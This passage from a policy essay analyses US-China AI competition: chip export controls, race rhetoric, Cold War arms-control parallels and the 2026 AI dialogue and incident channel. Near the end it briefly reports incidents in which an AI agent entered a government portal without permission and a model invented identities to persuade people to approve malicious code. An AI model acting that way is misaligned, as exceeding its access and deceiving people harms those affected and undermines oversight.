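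The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses almost no competitive language. It calls the United States the global leader but doesn't mention a race or China. It says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped arrange the incident channel with China two months earlier, so the department that negotiated with Beijing also helped write the new restrictions on it.

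Suspected chip diversion may explain the rule's timing better than talk of an AI race does. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. Congress was also pressing for tougher rules, and the House had passed a bill on remote access. A rule made in response to a suspected breach is weaker evidence for the critics than one prompted only by a speech, although fear of losing the race may have made lawmakers less tolerant of the breach.

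Trump also suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Lutnick expected restrictions to seriously damage relations. Trump was not as cautious about his words. In September, while his government was announcing an agreement with China, he had called beating China the main thing in the AI race.

### China's replies and its own controls

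The rule became public on 16 November and took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 17 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, a complaint Chinese diplomats had been making in the Council since 2022.

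Guo also said that the restrictions ran counter to "common understandings reached by the two sides". The commerce ministry made the same accusation that day and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries were accusing the United States of not keeping to what its president had agreed, and cooperation depends on trust that states will keep their agreements. Neither ministry specified which understanding the rule broke, though, and Washington may never have promised to leave chip controls unchanged.

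An earlier dispute followed the same pattern. In October 2026 Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, less than a month after the two governments had announced their dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory, but in the same statement it asked Washington to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). At least publicly, Beijing still supported talks after the restriction.

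China has increasingly answered with restrictions of its own. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths. In August 2026 it tightened controls on exports of drones and their key components, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presents these steps as a reply to American restrictions on Chinese companies. The dispute over rare earths was still unresolved after Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

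China's controls make the security dilemma worse. Even if nobody mentions a race, American officials who see Beijing withhold rare earths will want other suppliers, and Chinese officials who see Washington withhold chips will want Chinese ones. Each side can honestly call this self-protection, but as each becomes less vulnerable to the other's next restriction, both have less to lose from a complete break.

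Despite the quarrel and a new restriction, Trump and Xi still met and appeared friendly in public. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two hugged briefly in Shenzhen and that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

### Whether the controls are worth their cost

The security case for the controls rests partly on chips having both civilian and military uses. The same chip can run a hospital's software or help a military laboratory train a targeting system. An American exporter can check who buys a chip but has little power over what happens to it afterwards. If China's army can use computing power that civilians bought, a ban limited to military customers will not work very well. Supporters of tighter rules say rented computing power creates the same problem. Representative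 Michael Lawler, who introduced the House bill on remote access, said such access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls.

A lead could make cooperation less risky for the United States, since a state with capacity in reserve needs less trust to cooperate. But the same lead means that China needs more trust. If both countries slow down while China is behind, China has to believe that Washington won't use the pause to make its advantage permanent, and that is harder to believe when Washington wants the largest possible lead.

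Critics also say that the controls may defeat their own purpose. In the usual argument, as CSIS sets it out, Chinese chip designers had too few customers to become competitive with Nvidia, and could not attract more until they were competitive. By keeping Nvidia out, Washington would send customers and their money to Chinese firms, which could then improve. Sacks's remark that China was rejecting the H200 fits this prediction, since a government that wants its own chip industry has reason to refuse even the foreign chips it can get.

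Both sides could be partly right, because controls can slow China for several years and also help its industry in the longer run. Supporters who expect superintelligence soon will care most about the next few years. The argument over controls therefore depends a good deal on when people expect the important AI systems to arrive, and a government that expects them soon will accept more damage to trust in exchange for a temporary lead.

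### Looser rules at home

Race language could also make governments loosen their own safety rules. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. A government fears that its rival will get ahead, so it removes rules that might slow its companies down. The rival sees this and does the same. Neither gains a lasting lead, and both end up with more dangerous AI.

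Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true, and disputes all three. The lead a country gains must last, safety rules must slow its companies substantially, and the extra speed must add more to national security than the missing rules take away.

- On the lead, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
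- On the cost of rules, Abiri says that clear ones can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty.
- On security, Abiri warns that deregulation would soon make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, later help small groups to make biological weapons, and eventually lead companies to release systems that nobody can control.

The case against a lasting lead is persuasive but incomplete. A gap in test scores is not the same as a gap in military power, and even a few months' lead could matter if AI begins to speed up its own development. The second point is weaker because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Evidence that a rule improved car engines is of little use in predicting the effects of one that delays a new AI model until testing is finished.

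If Abiri is right on all three points, trust does not matter, because a government that becomes safer by keeping its rules should keep them even if it is certain that its rival will not. Race language would then do harm by persuading officials that safety is a concession to China, and trusting Beijing more would do little to correct that belief. Trust matters only if rules put a country at a disadvantage in the contest, so that each government would keep them if it expected the other to do the same.

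The American evidence for the first step, in which fear of China leads to looser rules, is mixed. The clearest case is the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a larger bill. Supporters openly warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but even that argument was not enough to get the ban through Congress.

In the other American cases, rivalry is one reason among several. Trump's January 2025 order on AI treated safeguards as a threat to "American technological leadership", which implies competition without naming China. In Paris a few weeks later, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it against other countries, but that is an argument for better security more than for fewer rules. The administration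 dislikes regulation on many subjects and might have made the same choices if China had no AI industry. Talk of a race may also have kept legislators from proposing rules, an effect that a count of failed bills would miss.

The theory that rivalry forces both sides to deregulate fits China less well than the United States. Washington loosened its rules, but China has required public chatbots to pass security assessments since 2023 and companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. In October 2026, its commerce ministry still described Chinese policy as putting equal emphasis on development and security.

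Chinese regulation only partly refutes Abiri, because much of it is about politically sensitive content. A government can censor chatbots strictly and still neglect the risk that a system escapes control. Regulation can also serve competition. Abiri cites a study arguing that Beijing used its enforcement campaign against internet platforms to push large companies towards technologies such as AI and driverless cars. Even so, China's rules show that a country can compete hard in AI without treating every rule as a handicap.

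### Scientists who work with rivals

From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Some of its best-known cases were against academics accused of hiding their ties to China, and several of those collapsed. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. In the results, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% said they were afraid to conduct research.

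The programme was an unusual mix of words and actions because its name singled out one country. When the department ended it, officials acknowledged that it had created a harmful impression of bias, but they continued to prosecute Chinese espionage. A survey repeated some years later could have shown whether scientists felt safer, but it would have been hard to tell whether this was because the name had gone or because the department had also become more cautious about bringing cases against academics.

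Joint work on AI safety continued despite fear among researchers. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often write papers with Americans. It kept that position throughout the China Initiative and through 2022, the last year with complete data.

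That record is encouraging, but it is only a ranking. China could stay first even as joint papers became rarer, if work with other countries also fell or China's lead was already large. The figures also end before ChatGPT had much visible effect on research. A large majority of American papers on AI safety had no foreign authors, so even the most common foreign partner contributed to only a small share of them.

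Cooperation between the two governments has been much more limited, roughly as one would expect if official rivalry obstructs official cooperation but leaves scientists some freedom. Scientists also have different reasons to cooperate. A researcher can work with a colleague whose expertise they need without deciding whether that colleague's government seeks dominance.

Governments have grounds to worry about some of this work. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety:

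- it may advance dangerous abilities everywhere;
- it may help the rival more than oneself;
- it may reveal secrets;
- it may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Some safety research is risky to share because it can also make models more useful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, began as safety research but also improved chatbots. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon is risky to share because the testers need to know things that governments keep secret.

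Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research and conclude that two may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. These are verification of agreements about AI and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling AI safely. For example, two laboratories can agree on how to report an accident without showing each other how their models work. The conclusion is a judgement about the risks of cooperating, and the researchers did not try to measure the benefits.

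Verification is the more valuable of the two when trust is low, and Washington and Beijing can develop the tools for it before either agrees to use them. A government determined to avoid any agreement might still refuse to help, but its refusal would suggest that it objected to the agreement itself and was not just afraid of being cheated.

### What timing could reveal

The damage that words did to trust is hard to measure from this history because governments choose words and restrictions for the same reasons. A strong new Chinese model might lead an American president to give an angry speech and tighten the chip rules. If Chinese trust then fell, the cause could be the speech, the new rules or the evidence of a closer contest. Speeches also give warning of what a government will do, so Chinese officials who became more suspicious after Sullivan's speech in September 2022 might have been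 offended by its tone or might have guessed that controls were coming.

Rhetoric and restrictions have occasionally moved in different directions. American language became much harsher in July 2025, yet China's speech at the Council that September was milder than in 2023. In November 2026, Trump was talking about his friendship with Xi when the new rule came out, and two Chinese ministries denounced the rule within a day or so. In these two cases, China's public complaints tracked restrictions more closely than they tracked talk of a race.

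However, public complaints are an imperfect measure of trust. Ministries are expected to protest against a rule that harms their companies, and Guo was answering a question at a regular press briefing. Officials have no similar duty to protest when a foreign president boasts, so they could say nothing and still come to value an agreement with that president less.

Better evidence would come from asking the same Chinese officials or advisers, several times a year, whether they expected Washington to keep a particular promise. If race language matters by itself, they should become less confident after a harsh speech even when no restriction follows, and more confident when the language softens but the controls stay. If only restrictions matter, their answers should change when a rule appears or they learn that one is coming. Election campaigns would be especially useful to study, because candidates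 talk more about beating China when a vote is near, whether or not China has done anything new. Speeches by politicians with no power over exports would also help, since they give less warning of future rules.

The November rule allows another comparison because it also requires licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington does not describe as rivals it has to beat. If their governments come to trust the United States much less, a restriction alone can damage trust. If they mostly accept the rule as a precaution against smuggling, either competitive language or the older rivalry must explain more of China's reaction. The comparison would still be rough, because the rule aims to keep chips from China but only to track them in the other five countries.

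## Negotiations between rivals, from the Cold War to the US–China talks on AI

Negotiations between rivals are a cruder test of the critics' claim than the timing of speeches and restrictions. If competitive framing prevents cooperation, governments that talk about beating each other should be unable to make agreements that matter. The United States and the Soviet Union competed openly for four decades and still made several such agreements, so the strong form of the claim is false. Their history also shows the harm race language can do and how two rivals recovered from it.

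### The missile gap

In August 1958, American intelligence agencies jointly judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that the government had let a "missile gap" open. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged belief in the gap by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

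Satellites then began to photograph Soviet territory. In a new estimate in September 1961, American analysts put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and expected no great increase in the following months. The missile gap was in America's favour, and even the new estimate was probably too high, since historians usually count only four operational Soviet launchers at the time.

The correction came too late to stop the race. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to protect the Cuban government and partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones. The deployment brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than they had ever been.

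Race language during the Cold War did its harm by spreading the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Satellite photographs corrected this error, which gentler speeches would not have done. Satellites are much less help with AI, because they can show the size of a data centre but not what the models inside it can do. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing to superintelligence, Washington could hold a mistaken belief about Beijing for much longer than it believed in the missile gap. But belief in the missile gap did not end cooperation. In the summer of 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

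### From a war scare to a treaty

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and two weeks later he announced a programme to develop defences against its missiles. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard. That month the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said events had dispelled any illusion that the policy of Reagan's government might improve. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, the first new American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles.

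Historians disagree about how close the Able Archer exercise came to causing war in 1983. A secret review for the American president in 1990 concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that the danger is largely a myth. Soviet fear of a surprise attack also predated the speeches of 1983, as Soviet intelligence had been watching for signs of one since 1981. On either account, the two governments trusted each other very little.

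In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch.

Reagan softened his language toward the Soviet Union before the two sides returned to negotiations. After Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in America intended it. Leaders in a security dilemma seldom notice that the other side is afraid of them. In January 1984, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the interests that ordinary Americans and Russians shared. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) emphasizes the date because it shows that he changed course more than a year before Gorbachev took power. The talks resumed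 in 1985, but the softer language did not produce a treaty.

Soviet conduct did more to rebuild American trust. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests for about a year and a half while the United States continued its own, and he let American scientists install seismic instruments near a Soviet test site. In 1986 his government accepted inspections of military exercises on Soviet soil, which earlier Soviet leaders had always refused. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also limit American missile defences. These steps were all costly signals, and Kydd used the end of the Cold War to illustrate his theory of such signals.

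It is harder to say what reassured Moscow, because Washington gave up less. The leaders' meetings may have helped, especially the one at Reykjavik in 1986, where Gorbachev could see that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Gorbachev also badly needed to spend less on weapons, so he might have accepted the treaty even if he trusted Washington no more than Andropov had. In any case, Reagan did not publicly disown the phrase "evil empire" until May 1988, after the treaty was signed.

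### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that a White House technology adviser and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side. A foreign ministry department led the Chinese side. Each government published its own account, and neither announced an agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the day as "setting up the table".

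Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control of nuclear weapons, which American officials had wanted China to endorse publicly since at least that May. This was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when Asia Society published its roadmap, before the talks of September 2026.

The promise not to let a computer start a nuclear war required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to do so and neither offered the other a way to check. It may still have been worth having, because a general who later proposes automating part of the launch process would have to ask the president to go back on a public commitment.

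The Geneva channel did not outlast Biden's presidency, and Asia Society attributes this mainly to how it was staffed. Its end is therefore a poor example of race language destroying cooperation. Any new government might have let the talks lapse, and Trump's has since started new ones.

### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 for the first of that year's summits with Xi. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Xi's broader aim appeared to be to gain time by extending the truce in the trade war and forestalling new American tariffs and export controls.

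Nothing visible happened until July, when news broke that officials would meet in September to discuss the risks of the most powerful models. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was pulling ahead, according to Asia Times (2026), and they expected tighter American controls to follow. China had just announced AI partnerships with 28 countries. If Chinese officials shared the commentators' view, they saw an offer to cooperate as a competitive move, much as some American analysts see China's proposals at the UN.

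Xiao Qian is more hopeful and favours narrow cooperation without waiting for trust. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents involving advanced systems multiplied.

American language became harsher just before the talks. In early September Bessent told an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". He also said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if Beijing came out on top, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). Both remarks are clear examples of the race frame. Less than two weeks later, on 20 September, Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, but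 Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that they also discussed AI. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, in the same week as the Security Council's briefing on advanced AI. He told Trump that the two countries could keep exchanging views on AI and guard together against its misuse. The summit ended with the agreement on a regular dialogue and the incident channel. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing and managing crises, which could matter as much as the channel if an AI system caused a clash between them.

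### Two texts for one agreement

The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The sentences on AI match almost word for word, so the differences are probably deliberate.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
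| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives the Chinese text, mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, Xi uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, and only Trump uses *chaoji zhineng*, or super intelligence.

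Chinese officials may be using the term "superintelligence" (SI) only to humour Trump. But researchers usually reserve it for systems that may not exist yet. If an ordinary AI agent, nowhere near that level, shut down a Chinese port, it would plainly have caused an AI incident, but an American lawyer who wanted to avoid an embarrassing report could argue that it was not an SI incident. Trump seems to mean all advanced AI by the term, so the problem is avoidable, but only if someone writes that definition down.

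The other differences matter less. Unlike "in November", "by November" would have allowed an earlier meeting. Both texts refer to the *next* exchange, which implies that the two governments counted the New York talks as the first.

The Chinese text also includes a call for a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Bessent's wording in November was "balance and reciprocity", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Because Beijing keeps asking for respect, it presumably cares to some extent how Washington talks about it, which slightly favours the critics of race language. But Beijing may equally want respect on Taiwan, or in the form of fewer restrictions on its companies.

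### Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries. His tone was very different from September's, but he had been speaking to Breitbart then and was now addressing an organisation devoted to relations with China.

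Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Xi called on both countries to communicate more about the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump listed farm products, energy and super intelligence as areas for more cooperation.

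At the same gathering, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that it could hold back innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). He had taken the same position at the UN in September, days before the White House announced the incident channel.

The most substantial result emerged a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he ranked the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

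A promise to involve humans in *any* military decision would bar a drone from choosing and attacking a single truck on its own, while a promise covering only *major* actions would allow it. The word "involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds. The Lima statement was much narrower, but it was clear because it concerned one decision that both presidents already kept for themselves.

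Beijing's published account does not mention an agreement on military AI. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with one, but he was speaking about AI in general and about what the two countries should do. Official accounts of summits leave out a great deal, so Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly. For now, his statement is the main evidence for the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Verifying compliance would be difficult even with good will, because a drone that waits for a human order looks the same from outside as one that does not.

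In the same interview, Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials may find it harder than Bessent does to separate the agreement from the competition, since a larger American lead requires them to trust the United States more.

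### What remains unsettled

Neither the United States nor China has said publicly what counts as an AI incident. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to do so if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, so officers on either side could tell from the text when they had to call.

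An AI incident is harder to define, because thousands of systems misbehave in small ways every day and the difference between a fault and an attack may lie in someone's intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by the political scientist Christopher LaRoche, who says the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common idea of how to respond. Either country could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack, which is the mistake the channel is supposed to prevent.

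The public statements also don't say who will staff the channel or what either side must do after an alert. Berkowitz notes that some people have likened it to the Cold War's "red telephone". The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link, and the agreement that created it specified the equipment and the cable and radio routes between the two capitals. As of 2026, the US and Chinese governments have published nothing as specific about the new channel. Staffing also seems to have helped end the Geneva channel. Technical staff who keep their jobs when presidents change could provide continuity and judge an alert better than the trade negotiators who arranged the new channel.

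It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. According to EconoTimes, the governments had still not announced a date by 17 November. As of early December 2026, news coverage had not confirmed that officials held a separate meeting. IANS had suggested in September that "next exchange" referred to the Shenzhen summit itself. Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard the presidents' hour-long meeting, which covered AI among many other subjects, as the exchange they promised. If so, they met the commitment formally but did little of the substantive work. Specialists may also have met privately, which would be a better sign.

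The arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, according to Ng, "we are never going to have a problem." Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that he saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability more durable (*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). That effort is unfinished, and a promise between presidents gives neither government much reason to trust the other's next leader.

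### Why they agreed, and on so little

One reading of this record is that cooperation survives race language. Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China won, and then spent a weekend negotiating with China about AI. Chinese officials knew what he had said and negotiated anyway. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe continued pragmatic contact with no let-up in the contest over chips and advanced models. The Cold War cases also fit this reading. Teng, a Chinese expert quoted in China Daily, makes the Cold War comparison directly and adds that cooperation "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection".

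This reading refutes the strong claim, but two rivals' willingness to talk is weak evidence that they would agree to restraint. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, subject to inspection. The agreements of 2026 have so far not led to the destruction or limitation of anything.

The second reading is that competitive language has kept cooperation thin. Some direct evidence supports this. The Straits Times reported that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He was giving the aim of winning a race as a reason not to cooperate further. His remark is not evidence, however, that he feared China would cheat.

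Competitive framing also gave both governments a way to dismiss warnings about AI. In September Amodei argued that stricter rules on advanced AI would need American and Chinese cooperation. Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Cooperation in a trust dilemma depends on fear of the shared danger, but each side was telling its public that this fear was the other's trick, and they could not both be right. Both governments soon moderated their tone, which suggests that the accusations were not firmly held.

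The 2024 talks in Geneva count against this second reading. Biden's officials used milder language, at least in public forums such as the Security Council, yet the talks produced no agreement. If wording largely determined how much the rivals could achieve, the 2024 talks should have achieved more than those in 2026. The comparison is rough, because AI became far more capable in between and the chip controls were in force both times. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, expects distrust to hinder progress and suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information. But he is referring to distrust between the governments, which has many sources besides speeches.

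On the third reading, the AI incidents of 2026 gave both governments an interest in talking that outweighed their rivalry. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Such incidents give a government reason to want a quick way to ask its rival whether a strange attack was intended.

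The dates fit this explanation only in part. Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue in May, before either case, so incidents cannot have started the talks, though concern about what new models could do may have. Geopolitechs had asked in the title of an earlier article whether Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, was restarting them. The dates fit the incident channel better, since the American side proposed its alert system for this kind of event in September, after a summer of such reports. Of the three readings, this one best explains why the rivals agreed on a channel for incidents and not, for example, on limits to the size of models.

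Trade probably contributed as much as any of this. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng were already meeting about tariffs, and China's list of results from Washington puts AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas. Both leaders wanted a calm year and needed things to announce. That would explain why they agreed on AI despite the race language but settled so few of the details. It also means that an unrelated dispute could harm the AI talks. According to Ng, the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.
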